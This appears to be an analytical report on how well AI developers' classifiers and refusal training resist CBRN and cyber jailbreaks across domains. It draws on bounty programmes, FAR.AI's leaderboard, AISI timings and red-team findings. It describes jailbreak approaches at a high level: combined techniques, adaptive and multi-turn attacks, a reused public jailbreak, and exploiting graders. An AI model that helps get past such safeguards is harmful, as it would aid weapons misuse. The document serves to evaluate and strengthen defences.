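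The Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 problems that virologists face in the laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the test leaves out some material that its makers judged too hazardous, and it "does not measure hazardousness per se". Researchers use all the techniques in it every day for beneficial work, so a classifier that blocks 72.3% of the questions already hinders them, and one that blocked every question would be useless to them.

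But neither score shows that the classifiers blocked the right questions. Suppose the developer wants to block 65 of 100 benchmark questions. A classifier that blocks exactly those 65 scores 65%. Another that blocks 40 of them and 25 acceptable questions also scores 65%, but misses more than a third of what it should block. To distinguish the two, Anthropic would have to label each question according to its own constitution and report how many were wrongly blocked and how many were wrongly allowed.

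### What has to be true for chemistry results to apply to biology

Anyone who expected a biology jailbreak to take about as long as a chemistry one would have to assume that the two classifiers were built by the same method, the questions were equally hard to get answered, the attackers were equally skilled and motivated, and both systems were equally strict about what they blocked.

The assumption about the method is the best supported. Anthropic used the same basic method for the CBRN prototype, the chemistry classifiers and the biology classifiers, and it worked reasonably well each time. Changing the model probably matters less than changing the classifier. In a sample of prompts from the invited study, 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. With both classifiers on, the figure fell to 0.5%. Since most of the protection came from the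 classifiers, results for one model may apply to another behind the same classifiers.

Classifiers built by the same method can still perform differently if their size or subject differs. In Anthropic's experiments, larger classifiers were consistently more robust, and the biology classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller than those in the chemistry challenge. Accuracy also depends on how hard the subject is. The chemical-weapons prototype wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry exam and 26% from a graduate-level one. If advanced biology is harder to separate from weapons work than advanced chemistry is, a developer using the same method for biology will have to accept more false positives or more successful attacks.

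Some questions are harder to jailbreak than others. In the invited study, more than 30 reports got a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four did for the hardest. If difficulty varies that much within one set of ten questions, there is little reason to expect it to be the same in two domains. Anthropic itself said that how easy a jailbreak is depends on the question, so robustness will differ if an attacker needs answers to easier ones.

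A model that Anthropic used to illustrate the value of its classifiers shows how much this could matter. It describes a project with 50 steps, all of which have to succeed. With an unguarded AI, the attacker has a 95% chance of completing each step. With classifiers, the attacker gets a full answer for 60% of the steps, as the best participant in the invited study did, and a half-detailed one for the rest, which gives a 50% chance. The average chance per step is then

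0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

and the chance of finishing the project falls by a factor of (0.95 / 0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000. Anthropic, which drew random samples from the model, reports a median of about 100,000.

If the questions in another domain were easier, and the attacker got full answers for 90% of the steps, the average chance would be 0.905 and the reduction would be a factor of 11. A moderate difference in difficulty therefore removes almost all of the calculated benefit. Anthropic warns that the model is only an illustration, since real steps are not independent and people can recover from mistakes.

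It is harder to judge whether the attackers were comparable to real ones. The challenge attracted people who were good at jailbreaking, and Anthropic offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Most real attackers would have less skill, and none would have the grader. But participants had only a week, compared with the months in Anthropic's threat model. Subject knowledge may matter too. In the invited study, many of the best reports exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers, for example with very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details. Someone who needed the answers to work would have to know enough biology or chemistry to judge whether a long answer was useful.

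The last assumption, that both systems were equally strict, is false, because Anthropic tuned the deployed classifiers to block fewer harmless requests. That change alone would let more attacks through, but Anthropic had also improved its training methods, and the replay test suggests that the improvements more than made up for it. These differences are a reason to trust the biology tests, which measured the new system at its own setting, over any calculation from the chemistry challenge.

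The combined evidence gave Anthropic good reason to think that its biology classifiers would stop most known attacks and make new ones harder to find. But it did not justify applying the 33-hour figure, or any other figure from the challenge, to biology. The evidence was weaker still for chemical weapons, because Opus 4 had no classifier designed for them.

### Do jailbreaks and defences carry over?

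FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 provide more direct evidence, because Timm and colleagues scored each jailbreak separately in five domains. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. They found universal jailbreaks for two of the four leading models they tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When Timm and colleagues combined known techniques at random, the universal jailbreaks they found tended to work in only one domain. Many more worked in at least three domains when experts chose the combinations. A jailbreak found in chemistry is therefore a good reason to test biology, especially if a skilled person designed it, but it may not work there. Failing to find one in chemistry is much less informative about biology. For example, Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology but many in the other four domains.

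Some defences do appear to carry over from one category of harm to another. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) describes a defence for models that read both images and text. The defence identifies a pattern in the model's internal activations that separates successful jailbreaks from refusals, and removes it. In one experiment, the researchers found the pattern using 100 examples from a single category, such as financial harm or violence, and tested the defence on four other categories, where it also appeared to work.

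This result is encouraging for refusal training but less relevant to a narrow classifier, which learns to ignore harms outside its scope. The experiment also used a small open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and covered five categories, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic has evidence of a different kind of carry-over, from old attacks to new ones. It divided about 16,000 prompts from the invited study by date, generated variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. The result supports Anthropic's claim that it can repair weaknesses quickly, but both halves came from the same study and used the same ten questions, so it doesn't show that a repair in chemistry would help in biology.

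### The 2026 tests and the problem of mixed questions

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a study of four classifier systems. Red-teamers tested each one by trying to get answers to eight CBRN questions. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
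|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Testers attacked the production version for an estimated 1,736 hours and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. This version also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but one vulnerability is too few for a firm ranking. If the production version had been as weak as the two-stage version, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding no more than one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it had been as weak as the oldest system, the chance would have been about 12%. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, but these were not, since one person may make thousands of attempts at a single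 idea. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before it tested the two newer systems.

Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Anthropic notes that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic doesn't report the results by domain, and a combined score can hide a weak domain. If two of the eight questions were about biology, a jailbreak that got answers to only those two would score too low to count as high-risk, although it might be universal within biology. One that got answers to only the other six would count. "No universal jailbreak" in a mixed test therefore means that no single method worked on every question, but individual domains could still be insecure. The same applies to the ten questions in the invited study.

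The study also suggests that jailbreak times in one test are a poor guide to those in another. Jailbreaks that got all eight questions answered took an average of 27 hours against the oldest of the four systems, which had the same basic design as the classifiers in the chemistry challenge. Successful participants in that challenge needed 50 hours. The two tests used different questions, classifiers and ways of measuring time, so nobody can tell which difference caused the gap.

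### What direct attacks on the biology classifiers found

Anthropic had people attack the biology safeguards before releasing Opus 4. They found several jailbreaks that could extract some dangerous information, though in most cases the answers were much worse than those of a model without safeguards. Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all the jailbreaks. It did not publish how many people took part or how long they spent, so there is no biology figure to compare with the chemistry challenge.

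Anthropic also tested what an attacker would gain from one of the jailbreaks. It gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. The group with the unguarded model wrote significantly better plans, while the jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group. The groups were small, and Anthropic warned against assuming the result applied to other jailbreaks.

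By 2026 the result no longer held for the best models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and measured how much accuracy they lost on five science tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, working at its highest effort, lost only 7.7%, partly because more capable models are better at handling requests disguised in complicated ways. The researchers recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to make a model's answers less accurate.

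They also tested an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, using 25 harmful biology questions. On the three guarded models, 92% to 100% of the requests got past the classifiers, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. This test was in the right domain, and its result was far worse than those of the human bounties.

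## How much does robustness differ between domains in the same model?

A tester who runs the same attacks in several domains can compare the domains directly. FAR.AI did this with seven models in June and July 2026. The UK's AISI had earlier timed its experts attacking a single model in biology and in other areas. Both found biology far better defended, although FAR.AI's grading may have exaggerated the difference.

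### The same attacks in five domains

For FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half were the expert-reviewed technical requests, and the other half openly stated a harmful purpose. The attacks were combinations of 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from publicly shared techniques. From more than 100 million possible combinations, Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

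Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so weak attacks were eliminated early. Each attack was first tried on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, it was tried on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, it was tried on all 72. An attack counted as universal in a domain if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%). Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful detail.

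Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's attacks did much better, with 385 of 500 universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

These totals include any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, so they don't show which domains a model is weak in. The next table gives the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, by domain. The estimates are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, draws attacks at random, tries each on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred.

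| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

An attacker seeking help with a chemical weapon could have bypassed the safeguards on two of the four models for the price of a few restaurant meals. FAR.AI would have missed this weakness if it had run its random search only in biology, where all four models looked equally strong.

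FAR.AI puts the cost at more than $14,200 wherever it found nothing. This figure is a statistical lower limit and is the same in all 12 cases, so it doesn't show that Fable 5 is stronger than Sol or that either is stronger in one domain than in another.

The order of the weaker domains also depends on how FAR.AI calculates the cost. In the table, chemistry is Grok's cheapest domain to jailbreak, and cyber is the most expensive apart from biology. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, lists cyber as the weakest, at $24 per jailbreak. That figure is the money FAR.AI spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, so a domain looks cheap if many of its jailbreaks are near-copies. The estimate in the table discounts near-copies and includes the cost of checking that a jailbreak is reliable. Both measures show the gap between biology and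 the other domains, but the ranking of the other four is uncertain.

Few jailbreaks worked in every domain. A few worked in as many as four, according to the notes for *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in which FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, discussed the results. Four was the maximum possible on Grok 4.5 because no attack was universal in biology.

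FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model to withstand readily available attacks of this kind in all the domains covered. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet it, despite their results in biology. Fable 5 and Sol withstood every attack in the test, but according to the announcement, this result is "not a certificate of safety".

### Where the filters are

Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's service blocked requests without a jailbreak before the model began to write. These are the rates for the technical requests.

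| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 80.6% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8% | 97.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% | 80.6% | 19.9% | 5.6% | 80.6% |

Gemini's service blocked nearly all the biology requests and almost nothing else, which strongly suggests that Google had built a filter for biology. Grok showed a similar pattern but also blocked some chemistry requests. In both models, the domain with the strongest filter was also the one where random search failed.

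Fable 5's service blocked every request, including those about explosives and radiological weapons, which Anthropic had not listed at launch as subjects of the new classifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters mostly covered biology and cyber. The 2.8% rate in chemistry is little evidence that OpenAI's first-stage monitor screens for chemical content, though the monitor may act later, while the model is writing. Sol still had no universal jailbreak in chemistry. Its training or a later check was evidently enough against these attacks, so a domain can be robust without a filter that acts before the model starts writing.

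A model's responses to direct requests are a poor guide to its robustness. Timm and colleagues made each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted it as answered if any attempt succeeded. Grok 4.5 answered seven of the 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear threats, four about explosives, three about cyber, one about biology and none about chemistry. Yet chemistry was its cheapest domain to break in the cost table.

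The comparison between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 is the closest thing in the study to a controlled experiment, because Timm and colleagues tested them about two weeks apart with the same requests, kinds of attack and graders. Ten of the red-teamer's attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, and random search found more of them overall on the newer model.

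A general improvement in the model should have helped in every domain, so SpaceXAI more likely strengthened its biology safeguards in particular. A single fix could have been enough if the ten jailbreaks were variations on one idea. The 75% threshold for a "universal" jailbreak may also make the change look larger than it was. An attack that used to work on 55 of the 72 requests and now works on 50 would no longer count as universal, but it would be almost as useful to an attacker.

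### What the graders missed

FAR.AI's red-team staff read 600 answers and compared their judgements with the automated graders'. The graders rarely marked a failed attack as a success, but they missed many real successes, the most in biology.

| Domain | Failed attacks counted as successes | Successes missed | Average score of a perfect jailbreak, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0% | 33.3% | 48.0 |
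| Explosives | 1.2% | 26.9% | 52.6 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% | 22.9% | 55.5 |
| Chemical | 7.6% | 19.0% | 58.3 |
| Cyber | 0% | 11.4% | 63.8 |

The last column follows from the one before it. If a jailbreak got a harmful answer to all 72 biology requests and the graders missed a third of them, they would credit it with 48, six short of the 54 required. If the misses were independent, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would reach 54 only about 8% of the time, while one that worked on every cyber request would almost always pass. The same standard was therefore much harder to meet in biology, and some of the attacks that failed to meet it there may have been universal.

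Timm and colleagues say that missed successes do not generally change their conclusions, because the graders' error rates were similar across the models they compared. That reasoning is fair for ranking models, but it doesn't apply to comparing domains, because error rates differ between domains by a factor of three.

The graders probably don't explain the whole gap. A perfect jailbreak for explosives would also average slightly less than 54, yet random search found universal jailbreaks for explosives on both Grok and Gemini. Misses may be less common when a jailbreak draws out full, detailed answers. The same graders also registered ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, so they were able to detect them. The 33.3% miss rate comes from only 60 successful attacks, 20 of which the graders missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 46%, and at the lower end a perfect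 jailbreak would usually pass.

A better comparison would adjust the threshold for each domain's error rate, or have people read the biology answers from the attacks that came closest to meeting it.

### What "none found" allows

Suppose that a share *p* of all the attacks in FAR.AI's pool would be universal against a certain model in a certain domain. The chance that 1,000 random draws all miss them is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

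*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If more than 0.3% of the pool worked, a search of this size would have found at least one working example more than 95% of the time. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 3/*n* after *n* attempts with no successes.

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and a limit of 0.3% does not rule out many. The pool contains more than 100 million combinations. If each was equally likely to be drawn, as many as 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 without contradicting the result.

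The limit also assumes that graders recognise any universal jailbreak in the test sample. If they recognised only 8% of perfect jailbreaks in biology, the upper limit there would rise from 0.3% to nearly 4%. The 8% figure is pessimistic, but it shows that finding no universal jailbreaks can be weaker evidence in one domain than in another.

This calculation does not apply to the 500 attacks that the red-teamer chose, because they were not a random sample. Their failure against Fable 5 and Sol may still be stronger evidence of robustness than 500 random failures would be, because the same person's choices raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. However, the attacks all came from one person working with the same 67 building blocks.

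None of these figures applies to an adaptive attacker, a person or program that reads the model's response, changes the prompt and tries again. Such an attacker can find prompts outside the pool. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because each needs its own long search against the live model, which would be too expensive to repeat across so many requests. It also tested the models only in ordinary conversations, without tools or long tasks.

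Tests of OpenAI's models show how much this omission matters. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. When FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 at the end of June, it found no universal jailbreak in any domain. The updates may have fixed the vulnerability, or FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks may have missed it.

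Test results for the next model, GPT-5.6, make the second explanation more plausible. According to the security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and countered each one, but AISI expected further work to uncover similar methods. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July.

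Fable 5 shows the same contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Attacks that only disguised the wording almost always failed, and most of the successes came from methods that adapted to the model's replies. In biology, Zhu and colleagues defeated Anthropic's classifiers with an adaptive method that the AI Security Institute had introduced in February 2026. Gleave thinks a determined expert could break the best-defended models in weeks.

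Biology safeguards also look weaker when testers count single answers instead of universal jailbreaks. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the technology company Cisco got biological-weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%, and that no model resisted completely. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because an attack can work on many individual questions without working on 75% of a varied set.

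### Five hours in biology, ten minutes elsewhere

AISI measures robustness by how long its experts need to develop a universal jailbreak that elicits answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Its experts can adapt as they go, so the method covers adaptive attackers, which FAR.AI's method excludes. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI compared biological misuse with other requests in one unnamed model and presented the result alongside three other comparisons.

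| What differed | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of request, same model | Other misuse: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours | 30 |
| Developer, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Access to the model | Downloadable weights: 20 minutes | Hosted by the developer: 5 hours | 15 |
| Release date six months apart, biological misuse | Older model: 10 minutes | Newer model: over 7 hours | More than 40 |

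In these examples, switching from biology to another subject within the same model made the attack easier by a larger factor than switching to the weaker developer's model did. Someone who chose a chatbot by its developer's reputation for safety would miss the larger difference, which is between subjects.

Davies, who works on AISI's red team, admits that the figures are rough. Each time seems to describe one attack on one model, and "other misuse" is a single group, so nobody can tell whether the ten-minute figure applies to chemical weapons or to a much less guarded subject. Some of the difference may also come from what attackers already knew. The ten-minute attack on the older model in the last row used a publicly known weakness, while the newer model required a new method. These times measure how long experts took to find a working attack, which depends on luck and experience as well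 as on the safeguard.

Protection also varied within domains. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, even in a category where other requests were well defended. Davies said the five-hour figure applied to "in scope" biological requests and called that category pretty narrow.

These numbers describe models released by October 2025, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed no newer comparison between domains among its publications in late November 2026. The gap has probably narrowed for cyber at the companies that now have cyber safeguards. AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, close to the five it had needed for biology in the earlier model, although the models and tests were different. AISI has published no comparable test for chemistry, radiological weapons or explosives.

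### Why biology is ahead

One possible explanation is that questions about biology are simply harder to jailbreak. A model with uniformly weak safeguards offers a test of this. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every direct harmful request. Under three kinds of attack, it gave harmful answers in 98% to 100% of cases in every domain: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism.

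The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare. The quickest was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it had a 100% success rate on the new one without any changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

If biology questions were inherently harder to jailbreak, attacks on DeepSeek should have succeeded less often in biology than in other domains. They succeeded almost every time, which rules out a large effect but could hide a moderate one. The difficulty of the question might still matter against stronger safeguards.

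FAR.AI's requests followed the same design in every domain, and the models recognised almost all of them as harmful. The experts disagreed over chemistry and explosives, which leaves some doubt about whether the requests were equally harmful. But that disagreement can't explain the weakness in cyber, or in radiological and nuclear threats, where the experts largely agreed.

Differences in grading are a more serious problem for FAR.AI's result, but they don't explain AISI's, which came from a separate test and is in the same direction.

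Targeted investment explains more of the evidence than any other factor. It is consistent with the filters that block biology and little else, the change between the two versions of Grok, and DeepSeek's failure in every domain. AISI also compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It concluded that robustness depends mostly on the effort a company puts into building and testing its defences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, for example, reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

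Gleave similarly says the effort went to biology because companies started there, their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and a safeguard needs about a year of work before it is ready for a commercial product. On this view, the other domains are behind partly because companies get to them later.

But investment and difficulty are partly linked as explanations, because the same spending gives more protection where harmful requests are easier to tell from harmless ones. AISI says subjects with fewer benign uses may be easier to defend without hindering legitimate work. Gleave thinks harmful and harmless requests are easier to tell apart in biology than in chemistry or cyber, and points out that programmers are among the AI companies' best customers.

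This may explain why Google and SpaceXAI protected biology first, but the other domains can be defended too. Fable 5 and Sol resisted the same attacks in all five domains. Fable 5 used broad filters, which once sent Gleave's question about how sake is fermented to a weaker model.

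## What happens to a red-team finding that falls outside the scope?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Within days, FAR.AI reported that it had tested the model for about six hours and found a jailbreak that elicited chemical-weapons content. Anthropic had presented its new safeguards as protection against CBRN weapons, so they appeared to have failed quickly.

Others pointed out that Anthropic had said in a footnote to the announcement that its strongest protections were limited to biology. One reader checked whether Anthropic had added the footnote after the jailbreaks appeared, but the earliest archived copies they could find already included it.

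FAR.AI later accepted the correction, explaining that it had missed the footnote when it wrote its first posts and that the rest of the announcement discussed CBRN weapons in general. It also disclosed that it had since got past the biology filters. The follow-up work took roughly 40 person-hours and produced a general method for extracting information in a range of settings. FAR.AI reported the weakness and Anthropic patched it. In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI describes the vulnerabilities it found in Opus 4 as critical.

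The chemical jailbreak counted against Anthropic's broad claim that its measures were robust for CBRN as a whole. Anyone who relied on that claim could fairly have expected a chemical jailbreak to take more than six hours. The jailbreak did not refute Anthropic's narrower claim about its classifiers, because Opus 4 had no chemical classifier.

The episode also shows why a developer should not ignore a report just because it is out of scope. The team that had broken the model in chemistry later broke it in biology, with a method that worked in several settings. FAR.AI has not published how the two attacks were related, so the first may not have been a step towards the second. But people who can break the less protected part of a model may well have the skills to break the rest, and a developer that stays in touch with them is more likely to hear about it if they do.

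The difference between six hours and 40 is consistent with the biology classifiers having made the attack harder, but it is a poor measure of how much harder, because one figure is the length of a test and the other is a rough total of people's time. Some people argue that tens of hours is a small obstacle for someone who plans to spend months on a weapon. The usual reply is that finding a jailbreak takes many suspicious requests, which give the developer's monitoring more chances to catch the attacker.

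### Would a bounty have paid for it?

Anthropic's terms did not make clear whether a chemical jailbreak of Opus 4 was in scope. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic (2025) had offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on CBRN subjects, in a test of classifiers it had not yet released. In its safeguards report of the same month, Anthropic described rewards for "universal CBRN jailbreaks of our real-time defenses". A chemical jailbreak fell under CBRN, but the real-time defences on Opus 4 were built for biology. On launch day, Anthropic also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public platforms, but only if they drew out information about biological threats.

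The terms had been wider in one respect in August 2024, when Anthropic offered to pay for universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity as well as CBRN. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), a flaw had to be repeatable and consistently produce a variety of bad outputs.

| Date | Programme | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic, by invitation | Universal jailbreaks in high-risk domains, including CBRN and cyber |
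| May 2025, before Opus 4 | Anthropic, by invitation | Universal jailbreaks on CBRN subjects |
| From 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, reports from public platforms | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, by invitation or application | Universal jailbreaks of the biological safeguards |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, public safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and evasion of account controls; no jailbreaks |
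| May 2026 | Anthropic, public bounty | Weaknesses in infrastructure and code; no jailbreaks |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, cyber programme | Possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |

Scope widened in 2026, mainly for cybersecurity and AI agents. After relaunching Fable 5 in July, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies. Anthropic invited submissions but didn't mention payment in the announcement. The programme also brought back a domain that Anthropic had named in 2024, so scope has changed less since 2024 than since 2025.

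OpenAI's public safety bounty covers harms that an ordinary security programme might reject. For example, it covers attacks in which planted text takes control of another person's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI handles some of them through occasional private campaigns, such as those on biological content in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2026).

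None of the three 2026 programmes in the table advertises a reward for a chemical-weapons jailbreak. The bounty Anthropic ran from April to September tested its biological-weapons classifiers. A private campaign could cover chemistry without the public knowing.

### Reports that earn no reward

Most companies that mention jailbreaks in their bounty rules exclude them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. More than a third had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Eleven vendors mentioned jailbreaks, and only three accepted them as eligible. By contrast, all nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it.

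The vendors gave several reasons for excluding various AI flaws. Eight wanted more evidence of impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five said the results could not be reproduced reliably. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and a complete fix may not be feasible.

Google's first reason makes sense in ordinary security, where the company protects one customer from another. It is much less convincing for weapons, because the user is the possible attacker and the victims are outside the conversation. A developer that applies the ordinary security test to a weapons jailbreak will underestimate how serious it is.

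A vendor may still accept a report that its bounty excludes. Piao and colleagues found vendors that pay nothing for AI flaws but accept reports of them through a separate channel. Anthropic does this in its public bounty and asks people to email jailbreaks and other safety problems to a dedicated address. An earlier Anthropic disclosure policy, which the company closed in May, had the same arrangement (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives users another address for the same kinds of problem. OpenAI may move a report between its safety and security programmes, and it considers rewards case by case for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

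No case of a jailbreak that either company turned away or rerouted under these rules appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell how often an unpaid email report leads to a fix.

A developer can also leave an out-of-scope problem to ordinary policy enforcement, which still covered chemical weapons on Opus 4. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists fraud, game cheating and cryptocurrency theft among the subjects outside its cyber classifiers. It says that separate classifiers block some of these and that it doesn't consider others harmful. A jailbreak for running scams might therefore be a real problem that a different team is responsible for.

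There seems to be no public example of a company handling an out-of-scope jailbreak through account enforcement. The closest documented example is a test within OpenAI's biological scope, in which OpenAI ran two days of red-team traffic on ChatGPT agent through its enforcement system. Every active tester was queued for high-risk human review, and staff banned the accounts. This is encouraging evidence that OpenAI can identify people who attack its biological safeguards. But a ban doesn't fix the jailbreak, so other people can still use it.

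### How OpenAI sorted 179 submissions

A developer may also decide that its policy allows the content a red-teamer reported. OpenAI describes this outcome in its account of red-teaming ChatGPT agent before the July 2025 launch.

Sixteen experienced testers, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, looked for jailbreaks. Each chose a scoring guide listing specific content from OpenAI's threat model and tried to get the highest score. They made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and flagged another 69 as safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious.

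Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI either patched each one by changing its moderation or product, or decided after manual review that the content was allowed. It didn't publish how many fell into each group, so readers can't tell how closely the scoring guides matched the policy on what was dangerous. If OpenAI allowed 15 of the 16, for example, the two differed widely.

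Deciding that content is allowed can be reasonable, because a scoring guide counts relevant details and some of those may be harmless in context. But the company that wrote the policy also judges the appeal, and outsiders can't read the disputed answers because they may be hazardous. OpenAI could publish the two totals without revealing any of the content.

The 69 extra submissions let testers report things they did not themselves consider unsafe. A tester who noticed a chemical weakness could perhaps have reported it this way too. But testers had no reason to look for one, because the scoring guides were about biology, even though the safeguards were for OpenAI's combined biological and chemical risk category.

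Government testers also worked within a scope that OpenAI set. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested prototype versions using specific biological questions that OpenAI supplied. The UK institute could also read the policy text and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, which made weaknesses easier for it to find than for an attacker. Its testing and OpenAI's patching ran for four rounds, starting with the o3 model and earlier safeguards. The institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven.

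A fixed set of questions spares testers from inventing hazardous ones and lets OpenAI compare results between rounds. But "universal" here can only mean that an attack worked across the biological questions supplied. If OpenAI left a dangerous subject off the list, even excellent testers would not have measured the safeguards there.

FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the same product and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of defence but not all. It concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested comparably. It also warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, and could fail together if someone defeated that monitoring.

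OpenAI's bounty, by contrast, required a researcher to complete several steps with one jailbreak strategy. A partial vulnerability would probably have earned nothing, although the people who found these three also identified a weakness in the overall design. Rules that reward only complete, universal jailbreaks can discourage people from reporting early signs of such weaknesses.

### When a finding changes the safeguards

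In its safeguards report, Anthropic promised to consult experts and watch how people used its models to check whether its classifiers covered the right subjects. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken its case, a senior official would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The weapons classifiers covered chemistry by June 2026. Anthropic had been considering extending them since the launch of Opus 4, and there is no public evidence that FAR.AI's finding prompted the addition of chemistry.

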